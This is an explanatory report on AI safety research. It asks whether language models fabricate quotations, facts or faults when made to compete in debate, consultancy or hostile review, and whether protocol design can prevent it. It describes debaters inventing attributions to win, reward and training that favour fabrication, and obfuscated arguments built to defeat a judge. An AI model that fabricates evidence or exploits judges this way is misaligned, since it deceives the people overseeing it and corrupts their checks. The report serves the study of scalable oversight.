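# Fabrication by language models under competitive pressure, and whether design can prevent it

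## What counts as fabrication, and what "inherent" could mean

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or respond to writing. Language models sometimes report things that don't exist, such as a quotation that isn't in the book, a study nobody ran, or a bug in working code. Researchers and companies also make models compete, by having two models argue opposite answers before a judge or telling one to find everything wrong with another's work. They hope the contest will expose errors that a single model would not. In some of these contests, the models invent quotations, facts or faults. If particular rules, prompts or training methods cause this, people can change them and keep the contest, but if competition itself causes it, they would have to stop holding contests to prevent it.

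In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model debated questions about old science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. One question was what a man called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator are both visitors to Earth. Paul is researching for a meat trust, since his people consider humanoid flesh a delicacy, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. One debater had to argue that Paul was scouting for the tourists, which no passage supports. It quoted the narrator's speech about the tourists word for word but attributed it to Paul. When its opponent objected, the debater presented an exchange in which the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth and Paul replies with that speech. In the story, Paul answers that question by talking about the meat.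 A quotation-checking program had marked the speech as genuine, and the human judge, who leaned towards the wrong answer with 55 percent confidence, gave the mark as a reason.

Four things in that debate recur wherever models compete: an assigned goal (to argue that Paul scouts for tourists), a source (the story), a judge, and a reward (the verdict). The reward can be more detailed than a verdict. For example, the judging rubric in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) ranks specific statistics and named examples above general ones, so a model gets more credit for an invented statistic than for an honest general claim unless somebody checks the statistic.

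In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent; in the version that Khan and colleagues ran, the judge could question the model. In hostile review, a model has the job of finding faults in a proof, a paper or a program. The source is the work under review, and the typical fabrication is a fault that isn't there. In a contest for an audience, models compete for votes, clicks or sales before a crowd that will rarely look anything up. In all four adversarial setups, the pressure comes from roles and rewards, not from an attacker who plants false text in the model's input.

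### Invention and its neighbours

A fabrication is a specific claim, quotation, citation or fault that the model presents as real and that has no basis in the source or the world. Plenty of bad argument falls outside that definition. Suppose a story (a made-up one) about a lighthouse keeper who quits. He coughs for three weeks and a doctor orders him ashore. The owner paid him late once, in March. He has two letters, one from the owner and one from his sister, and he burns his sister's. A debater who must argue that he left over a quarrel with the owner might write any of these lines:

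- "On his last night he tells the owner, 'I won't work another day for you.'" This is fabrication. The story has no such meeting and no such sentence.
- "He burns the owner's letter." This is an honest error, if the model has mixed up the two letters. A letter does burn.
- "The owner never paid him on time." One late payment has grown into a habit, which is exaggeration.
- "The owner paid him late in March." True, but selective: the debater leaves out the cough and the doctor.

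Error and fabrication are hard to tell apart because a mix-up and an invention can look identical on the page, and a transcript doesn't show intent. A workable test is whether the claim could be a garbled version of something in the source. Paul in Tangier is hard to classify by that test. The quoted words are real, and the dialogue has so few speaker tags that a careless reader could confuse the two men. But a simple misreading is less likely because the debater repeated the attribution and added detail after its opponent had corrected it, and because the opponent, a copy of the same model, read the passage correctly when its own assigned answer depended on doing so. It seems fairest to call the quotation genuine, but the attribution and the exchange built around it fabricated.

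How firmly a model states a claim also matters. In another transcript from Khan and colleagues, a consultant argues that a man named Conners is angry because a senator "chewed out" Conners over a subordinate's behaviour. The story has no such scene. After the human judge asked twice for the passage, the consultant admitted that the text contained no direct confrontation and that it was inferring one. The inference was weak, but the consultant was no longer presenting an invented event as fact, and the judge chose the right answer with 85 percent confidence.

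Selective evidence is in one way harder to deal with than fabrication, because checking each sentence turns up nothing false. One consultant in the same experiments had to argue that a stranger in a small town was using a false name, when in fact he came from another star. It quoted several townspeople who had never heard of him and left out a line about his people's travels from their home near Canopus, and the judge reached the wrong answer. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes the same problem for a policy-debating program. Even with an archive of real evidence, cherry-picking can yield claims that are "factually referenced but misleading".

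Contestants can also win over judges through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) set up debates about detective stories. Both models were told not to fabricate facts or bring in outside evidence, and each side opened with preselected facts that favoured it. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches with jargon, padding, fallacies or anchoring (exploiting the weight that people give to whatever they hear first). Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). This probably overstates the effect, since the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six model judges. Still, the result means that eliminating fabrication would leave a good deal of misleading argument in place.

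False sources complicate the definition further. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) staged debates about COVID-19 and gave the debaters both accurate pages and misinformation to cite. A debater that correctly cites a misinformation page repeats a falsehood but has not fabricated one. To give the debaters enough material, the researchers also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to expand short search snippets into longer texts. They report taking care to keep these faithful to the originals, but in principle a debater could quote its source exactly and still produce a sentence that never appeared on any web page. Anyone counting fabrications has to decide beforehand whether "source" means the text the model received or the original web page.

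Many authors use "confabulation" to mean fabrication. According to *Confabulation* (2024), some prefer the word because it doesn't imply malicious intent, which distinguishes the output from deliberate fabrication. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for wrong output that persists through any change to the prompt or sampling settings. Fabrication as defined above need not be intentional or persistent.

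### Three ways of counting

Two people can count the fabrications in the same transcripts and reach opposite conclusions about competition. Suppose someone runs 100 consultancies and 100 debates on the same questions, and the debates are longer and contain more claims. Opponents in the debates expose some of the fabrications, and an editor removes those before anyone else reads the text.

| | 100 consultancies | 100 debates |
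|---|---|---|
| Specific claims made | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Fabricated claims | 40 | 60 |
| Transcripts with at least one fabrication | 20 | 50 |
| Fabrications struck out | 0 | 45 |
| Fabrications that reach the reader | 40 | 15 |

Between consultancy and debate, the share of claims that are fabricated falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, the share of transcripts containing any fabrication rises from 20 percent to 50 percent, and the number of fabrications that reach the reader falls from 40 to 15. The right measure depends on the purpose. A lawyer about to file a document would care about the rate per transcript, because even one fabrication matters. Someone studying how readily a model fabricates would want the rate per claim, because a longer text offers more chances to fabricate. Someone acting on the finished output would care about the number that reaches the reader.

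Experiments on debate often report the judge's accuracy, which doesn't measure how much the debaters fabricated. In the human trials that Rahman and colleagues ran, judges were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate and 60.0 percent after a consultancy. Debate could have this advantage whether debaters fabricated less than consultants or more, as long as the judges saw through enough of the fabrications.

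### Where a remedy can act

Prevention by construction means designing a system so that it cannot produce a given kind of fabrication. Khan and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Perez and colleagues whose debaters could only extract statements from the source text. Debaters could not invent a sentence under that rule, but one could still answer the question about Paul by quoting the narrator's speech on its own, leaving the judge to draw the wrong conclusion. Any such guarantee covers only the kind of fabrication that the designers wrote the rule to exclude.

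An in-loop check delivers its result to the judge or the models before the decision. The program that marked quotations in the Tangier debate was one, and the judge's repeated request for a passage about the senator worked as another. An opponent can also serve as an in-loop check, though a partisan one. In the Tangier debate, the opponent correctly objected to the false attribution twice and still lost. An in-loop check can therefore fail because it misses the fabrication or because the judge doesn't believe the result.

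Post-hoc catching happens on finished output, after somebody has decided the contest. When their human trials were over, Khan and colleagues reviewed the 161 of 953 verdicts in which a judge had chosen wrongly, reading the transcripts alongside the relevant parts of the stories. Such a review can find what the judge missed and keep it from going further, but it cannot change the verdict. The winning model still benefits unless someone uses the findings to set later rewards.

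### Three claims inside "inherent"

People who call fabrication inherent to competition may mean that competition can produce it, that competition makes it more frequent, or that no design can get rid of it. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

The weakest claim is that competition *can* produce fabrication, and a few clean cases would establish it. In a clean case, a model invents something during a contest but gets the point right when given the same story and question with no side to defend. The Tangier debate comes close, because the copy of the model on the other side got the point right, but that copy also had a side to defend. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that models make all the same inventions when nothing is at stake.

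Even where the claim holds, assigning a model a false answer to defend does not always make it fabricate. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, which they attributed to training that promotes honesty. They chose their reading-comprehension questions partly because debaters rarely conceded on them, since long stories contain many quotations that can make a wrong answer look plausible. On other question sets concession was common, and rewording the prompts did not prevent it. The models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and later ones may concede less readily.

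The researchers also treated concession as a defect. Their prompts told consultants to remind themselves how important it was not to concede. They told the model that critiqued draft arguments to steer debaters away from conceding, even when the text contained no supporting quotation. After one small wording change in the consultant prompt, concessions affected an extra 3 percent of questions. So at least some of the pressure in this competition came from written instructions that the researchers could have removed.

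Showing that competition *raises the rate* of fabrication requires a suitable control. Comparing debate with consultancy isolates only the effect of an opponent, because a consultant also has an assigned side. The proper control is the same model with the same source, question and word limit, free to pick either answer or to report that the text doesn't decide the matter. Its instructions must match as well. The consultant prompt that Khan and colleagues used included the advice that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". If only the competing model is given a sentence like that, any difference may come from the permission it gives rather than from competition.

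Models in the control group will sometimes fabricate too. People invent answers even without a rival. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset of people's answers to questions they could not answer. In one, a person invented a flat 15 percent withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65 for an American retirement account. The claim that competition raises the fabrication rate fails if, across a fair range of tasks, competing models fabricate no more often than the control group by a measure that the experimenters fixed in advance. The claim could also be true of consultancy and false of debate, where an opponent may make invention risky.

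The strongest claim is that *no design can remove* fabrication. One counterexample would refute it, provided the models still compete and still make useful claims, since a debater that never makes a claim never fabricates. It must also be clear which kind of fabrication the design removes, because eliminating invented quotations doesn't show that false attribution can be eliminated too. Experiments cannot establish the claim, because an untried design might succeed however many others have failed. Only a mathematical proof could support it, and a proof would apply only to models that fit its assumptions and to the kind of false output it defines.

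## What the impossibility theorems prove about false output

Two papers prove limits on how accurate language models can be, but both use "hallucination" more broadly than "fabrication", so their titles don't settle whether design can remove fabrication. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses statistics to derive a minimum rate of false statements, and it counts any plausible falsehood as a hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses the theory of computation to prove that every language model gets some questions wrong. It counts any answer that differs from the correct one, which would include an arithmetic mistake.

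### Facts that appear only once

Before a company turns a language model into a chatbot, it trains the model to predict text from a huge collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Kalai and Vempala analyse a base model under conditions that should favour accuracy: the training text contains no errors, the world never changes, and each document states at most one fact. The model generates documents without a prompt.

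Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out if it never saw it in training. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in comparisons such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model could work those out from the rules of arithmetic without having seen them.

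The model must also be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gives a 30 percent chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group the statements that the model generates with equal probability. The model is calibrated if each group makes up about the same share of its output as of the facts in real documents. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 statements about lunches a probability of 0.01 percent, so that together they make up 10 percent of its output. The model is calibrated on this group if they also make up 10 percent of the facts in real documents. If only ten of the statements are true, and those ten account for the whole 10 percent, the model is still calibrated, but 99 percent of what it generates from the group is false.

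A calibrated model must give some probability to statements outside its training data, and a classic method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much from the facts that appear exactly once (singletons). If a sample contains many singletons, it probably missed many more facts. Suppose the training documents contain 10,000 observations of facts, and 2,000 facts appear exactly once. Then about 2,000/10,000, or 20 percent, of the facts in fresh documents would be absent from the training data. To stay calibrated, the model has to give at least roughly that much probability to statements outside its training data. Nearly all of that 20 percent goes to false statements, because the model has no way to pick out the true ones and the false ones vastly outnumber them. For example, only one statement correctly names the lunch Wilkins ate on Tuesday, while thousands could name a different one.

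The exact bound subtracts some corrections. With at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents and miscalibration measures how far the model departs from calibration. For n = 10,000 the last term is 0.07, so a perfectly calibrated model is certain (at that confidence) to err only about 13 percent of the time, even if true statements are a negligible fraction of the possible ones. For a million documents the term shrinks to 0.007 and the guarantee comes close to the full 20 percent. This version of the bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala then construct a calibrated model whose error rate never exceeds the singleton share, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general.

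The theorem leaves out two kinds of falsehood that matter a great deal in contests. The first is invented references. Books and articles usually appear many times in training data, in other people's citations, on CVs and in indexes, so few of them are singletons and the theorem doesn't explain why models make them up. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as a model too small to store every title. The second is errors about a source the model has been given. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for these, because a program that could check each statement against the source could filter out the false ones. The false attribution in the Tangier debate was an error of this second kind.

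### A truth that no model matches

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that returns one answer to every question, and the truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to every question. Their proof is a diagonal argument, the method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list the models in a set, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and they number the questions. Then they construct a truth function that disagrees with the first model on the first question, with the second model on the second question, and so on. Here is a small version in which every answer is a number (the figures are made up):

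| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Constructed truth | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The bottom row adds one to each answer on the diagonal (4, 2 and 5), so every model is wrong at least once. The same method works for an infinite list of models. A stronger version makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all models up to the same number in the list, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Since a list can contain just one model, every computable model has some truth function that it gets wrong infinitely often.

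This holds for any architecture, training data or prompt. But the truth function is constructed only so that every model on the list fails, and the proof doesn't imply that anyone would ever ask about it. Xu and colleagues also name some more ordinary problems, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, or over a quadrillion for n = 50, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of its input cannot list them all. A model that tried would probably return an incomplete list, which is a very different error from inventing a quotation.

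Xu and colleagues also note that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. Their theorem about individual models stops applying once a model gets information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database or a search engine.

### How far the replies narrow the result

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely be wrong, because those questions may seldom come up. If a whole number is drawn so that 1 comes up half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth, and so on, the chance of drawing a number larger than 20 is about one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such numbers. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument's conclusion that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but prove that training can still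 make the probability of meeting one of those inputs arbitrarily small.

The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorises the question-and-answer pairs in its training data and returns a blank for any other question. With enough data, it has stored almost every question it receives. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and the stored answers must all be correct. An alphabet of 27 characters already gives about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. They don't recommend building such a program, but conclude that when real models make errors often enough to matter, the cause is the data or the algorithm and cannot be the diagonal argument. They count a blank as an error wherever the question has a proper answer. For this report, the program's error rate matters less than the fact that it never fabricates by the definition used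 here, because a blank asserts nothing.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and colleagues extend the statistical theorem to models that respond to prompts and can reply "I don't know". If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The extended bound is more limited than the original because it needs much more data before it guarantees anything. Its correction for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, is about 0.90 when N is 10,000 training examples, which exceeds the 20 percent and leaves no guarantee, and about 0.015 when N is 100 million.

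Kalai and colleagues nonetheless call hallucinations "inevitable only for base models". They describe a system that never hallucinates, which has a database of answers to a fixed set of questions and a calculator for sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that systematically gave some group of statements too much or too little probability could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a chatbot, trains the model for other goals and can break calibration. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards.

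Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general inequality, which covers errors about a text in the prompt. It uses a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and a statement is classified as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate on this test. A model can fail the test because it is bad at the task, even when it isn't missing any facts. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A debater that misreads its source could be making this sort of error, in which case the remedy is a model that reads more accurately.

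A model that gives up calibration to avoid false output would have to give up innovation as well, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, where the training data is all true, a model that produces a falsehood must be innovating. Das and Srivastava prove that the converse almost always holds. If the world contains at most K facts and there are U unseen statements, an innovating model hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U, calibrated or not. With 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, that probability is at least 99.9 percent. For the same figures, there is at least a 95 percent probability that at least 98 percent of the model's innovative output is false. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements puts most of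 it on falsehoods, and if it concentrates the probability on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

This proof assumes that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. It therefore doesn't apply to the calculator, which can correctly produce a sum that nobody has written down, or to a model that draws a sound conclusion from a story. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on the truth of a model's output may reduce hallucination even while innovation continues. An opponent who checks claims might supply some of that feedback, though Das and Srivastava don't study such an opponent.

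### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Chatbots can say "I don't know", but they often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that models guess because developers tune them to do well on tests, and most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

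The calculation is short. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

while an abstention scores 0. Guessing pays whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365. Looking things up doesn't change this, because a model whose search has turned up nothing still gains by guessing.

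Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t, states it in the question, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer now has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, and so when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2 here, which doesn't match its own formula.)

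| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With the penalty, a model that is 60 percent sure has a higher expected score if it abstains. Experiments are needed to show whether a model trained under such a rule would learn to judge its own chances of being right well enough to follow it.

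### Opponents and assigned sides

These theorems concern calibration, singletons, computability, and the rarity of true statements among possible ones. None of them assumes an opponent, an assigned side, or a judge to persuade. A base model generating text outside a competition meets the statistical premises as well as a model in a debate does, and probably better, since the models in debates have usually been through post-training. The theorems therefore predict errors in the control group too, and they give no reason to expect more errors from the models that compete.

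The diagonal argument helps even less in telling the two groups apart. Xu and colleagues treat several models working together as a single model. By the same reasoning, two debaters and a model judge, run as one program, are a single computable function. There is some truth function that this program gets wrong, and the same is true of each debater alone.

Kalai and Vempala come closest to the subject when they list causes of hallucination that their theorem doesn't cover. One is an adversarial prompt, such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no true continuation. An order to quote the passage where Paul scouts for tourists is similar, since the only truthful response is that no such passage exists.

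The importance of abstention does carry over to contests. A model can escape the statistical bound by abstaining, and it can escape the diagonal argument by never answering. A setup that forbids abstention rules out both escapes. Khan and colleagues came close to forbidding it when they told consultants to remind themselves not to concede. Scoring can have much the same effect without an explicit ban. If conceding counts as a loss, and arguing and losing is scored no worse, a debater gains from making any claim that has some chance of success. The same is true under right-or-wrong grading, except that p is now the chance that the judge believes the claim.

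Forbidding abstention still doesn't always force a model to fabricate. A debater defending a false answer can quote real passages selectively, as the consultant did by leaving out the stranger's home near Canopus. Fabrication is unavoidable only when the model must make a specific claim and has no true one to make. For example, a hostile reviewer who must report at least one fault in a flawless proof has to report a false one, and no theorem is needed to show this. Letting the reviewer answer "no fault found" restores a truthful option, but the scoring has to make that option better than reporting a doubtful fault. Suppose the reviewer suspects a fault that has a 10 percent chance of being real. If a real fault earns 1 point and a false one loses no points, reporting it earns 0.1 points on average, against 0 for reporting none. With the 3-point penalty for a false fault, reporting it loses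 2.6 points on average, provided that somebody checks whether the fault exists.

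## When an invented claim pays

Suppose a debater has to defend an answer that nothing in the source supports. It can argue honestly from weak evidence or invent a passage. Four probabilities determine which choice wins more often. The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are made up.

- q0 = 0.30 is the chance of winning with an honest case.
- q1 = 0.55 is the chance of winning with a fabrication that nobody catches.
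- qc = 0.10 is the chance of winning after somebody catches the fabrication.
- d is the chance that somebody catches it before the verdict, which here means that the judge accepts that the passage is fake.

A debater that fabricates wins with probability

(1 − d) × q1 + d × qc,

which is greater than q0 exactly when

d < (q1 − q0)/(q1 − qc) = 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56.

A check that catches half of all fabrications is too weak, because the fabricator still wins 32.5 percent of the time, against 30 percent for the honest debater. If the check catches 70 percent, the fabricator's chance falls to 23.5 percent and honesty becomes the better strategy. A debater whose evidence already gives it a 55 percent or higher chance of winning honestly gains nothing from this fabrication, even when nobody checks.

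A check after the verdict can't change who won, so qc equals q1. The fabricator therefore wins 55 percent of the time whatever d is, and even a perfect check doesn't deter fabrication within the contest.

A later penalty can restore the deterrent. If the debater loses F wins for each fabrication found afterwards, fabricating is worth 0.55 − dF, which exceeds 0.30 when d is below 0.25/F. A penalty of 0.45 wins gives the same threshold as the check before the verdict, and a penalty of one full win lowers it to 0.25. A penalty smaller than 0.25 wins never deters fabrication, even if the check finds every case.

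### Training, selection and prompting

The inequality shows which behaviour earns more, and training by reward favours that behaviour because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the debates it won. If the model wins more often when it invents passages, it will invent more of them, without ever having to estimate d. Selection has a similar effect. A program that drafts several speeches and submits the one a judge model scores highest will tend to submit one with an invented passage if the judge gives such speeches higher scores.

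A model that has only received a prompt may not respond to payoffs. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) give three reasons why a model might produce deceptive text: its training data contained examples, its developers rewarded it for deceiving, or it has learned what kind of text usually follows an instruction such as "persuade X to donate money". They reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can produce true output but deceives selectively when rewards or instructions favour deception.

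A model told to win a debate might invent a quotation just because persuasive writing is full of quotations. A strict checker would then not change how often it does so, unless the prompt mentioned the checker or somebody trained the model on the results. One way to test this is to tell the model that a program will check every quotation and see whether it fabricates less. If it doesn't, a better check still protects the judge but doesn't reduce the number of fabrications.

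### The argument that honesty wins

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate on questions that people can't judge unaided. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training should push both debaters towards honesty, because lying would lose debates. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

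One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a debate can expose a false claim. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Bob challenges her, so she has to split the count, and she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the second half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges that half. Alice now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks the later range again, and she claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. After his next challenge she has to say that either 15 or 16 is prime, and the judge can check that without knowing anything about the other numbers. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

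Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question. The judge needs only polynomial time, but the proof lets the debaters compute without limit. They present the result as an analogy for debates with human judges.

Irving and colleagues also assume that some fabrications are already impossible. When the source is too large for the judge to read, the debaters reveal parts of it, and they write that debate "only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". So in a debate about a story, the quotations have to be real before the contest can start to favour the truth. Irving and colleagues give no reason to expect that competition alone will keep them real.

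The experiment in *AI safety via debate* met this condition. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued for different digits, one of them correctly. They took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that couldn't see the rest of the image. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels, but the honest player won 88.9 percent of the debates. The players could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter any, so the experiment tested selective use of evidence rather than fabrication.

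In that experiment, the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and without this rule the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4 percent. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The paper suggests that this happened because players could reveal only the lit pixels. An honest player therefore couldn't prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Somebody who objects to an invented quotation has the same difficulty, because no excerpt can show that a sentence appears nowhere in a book, so the judge has to be able to search the whole text.

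The players in the original proposal also choose what to argue, and both may give the same answer, but Khan and colleagues assigned the sides. A debater that fabricates while defending an assigned false answer doesn't contradict the claim by Irving and colleagues, which is about which answers win. A better test of that claim is whether the honest opponent loses, as it did in the Tangier debate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises what seems to be the most serious doubt, whether truth has the advantage in debates on subjects where people can't easily check the facts.

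### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob could corner Alice because he knew which half of each range contained the false count. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on debates between people about physics problems. The honest debaters often didn't know where the falsehood was.

They first addressed more ordinary tricks. Some debaters made vague statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them. For models, the researchers' remedy was cross-examination, which saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and lets the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. Cross-examination should also help against an invented scene, since the debater has to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself.

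Another problem was overclaiming. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 percent and its opponent says 99.99 percent. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the opponent wins 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident errors. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, for example, the honest debater averages −0.098 and the overclaimer −0.184. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same kind of fix for tests, a penalty for wrong guesses.

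They had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so there must be a flaw somewhere, but neither knows where. Their simplest example is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a number with hundreds of digits, has any prime factors. A standard test shows that it does. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. One of those statements is false, but an opponent who always knew which one could factor RSA-2048, which is far beyond any practical computation. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the judge could see that factoring is much harder than running the test.)

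They also give a method for constructing such arguments in logic. To defend a false claim F, someone picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. Each is then defended with another pair built the same way. Two rounds produce four claims and ten rounds produce 1,024, with only one false claim in each case. A judge who checks one of the 1,024 at random finds the flaw about 0.1 percent of the time. To reach the threshold of 0.56 in the model above, the judge would have to check about 570.

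By the definition used here, the false claim is a fabrication, since the debater presents a coin toss as something it knows. But an honest argument can look the same to the judge. It may also be long and fail if it contains a single error, and a dishonest opponent can say that there is a flaw somewhere. The judge will reject good arguments if it believes such accusations and accept bad ones if it ignores them. Invented quotations are much easier to deal with, because anyone with the full text can search it.

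### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making one debater write out its whole argument, so that the opponent can check every step for flaws. The opponent then names a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the judge consults human raters a fixed number of times, however long the argument is.

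Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the first debater leaves out a study and claims a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent objects, human raters examine the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75 percent. Under these rules, an opponent could expose an invented study by pointing to the entry and asking the judge to look it up.

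When raters can disagree in this way, the honest side is guaranteed only at least a 60 percent chance of winning a debate. But if it has a 60 percent chance in each of 101 independent debates, it has about a 98 percent chance of winning the majority.

The guarantee holds only under strong assumptions. A person must be able to check the complete argument, at least in principle, and the debaters must be able to predict human judgements very accurately. If raters are consistently wrong about some questions, the proof doesn't apply. Small changes in the raters' answers also mustn't add up to a large change in the conclusion. The protocol limits this with a number K. If no answer's probability changes by more than 1 percentage point, the probability of the final result may change by at most K points. The number of human judgements grows with K².

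The most serious limitation is probably the length of an argument that people can judge. A model may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version they can judge may be too long to write down.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use competition for a mathematical reason. Some classic results show how a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover's work, but these methods can fail when the work depends on human judgements that nobody has reduced to a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless presents single-prover protocols for computations of this kind, so a designer may be able to get efficient checking without competition, at least for some problems.

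### Making the estimator doubt every claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a later protocol that keeps the arguments short by giving the opponent an easier job. Alice breaks her answer into smaller claims, and Bob gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They break that claim down the same way and continue until a person judges the last one. Alice earns a reward only if she gets the direction of Bob's error right, and a larger error earns her more.

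Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Bob never has to find the false claim, while Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities without knowing any more than he does about which claim is false.

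Bob can also cast doubt on honest arguments, so the protocol guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning a quarter of the supporting studies would remove the majority, and ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to hold, ρ can be as high as 100. Alice must also be able to correctly answer every smaller claim she makes. Bob's guarantee doesn't require stability, so when a true argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting it.

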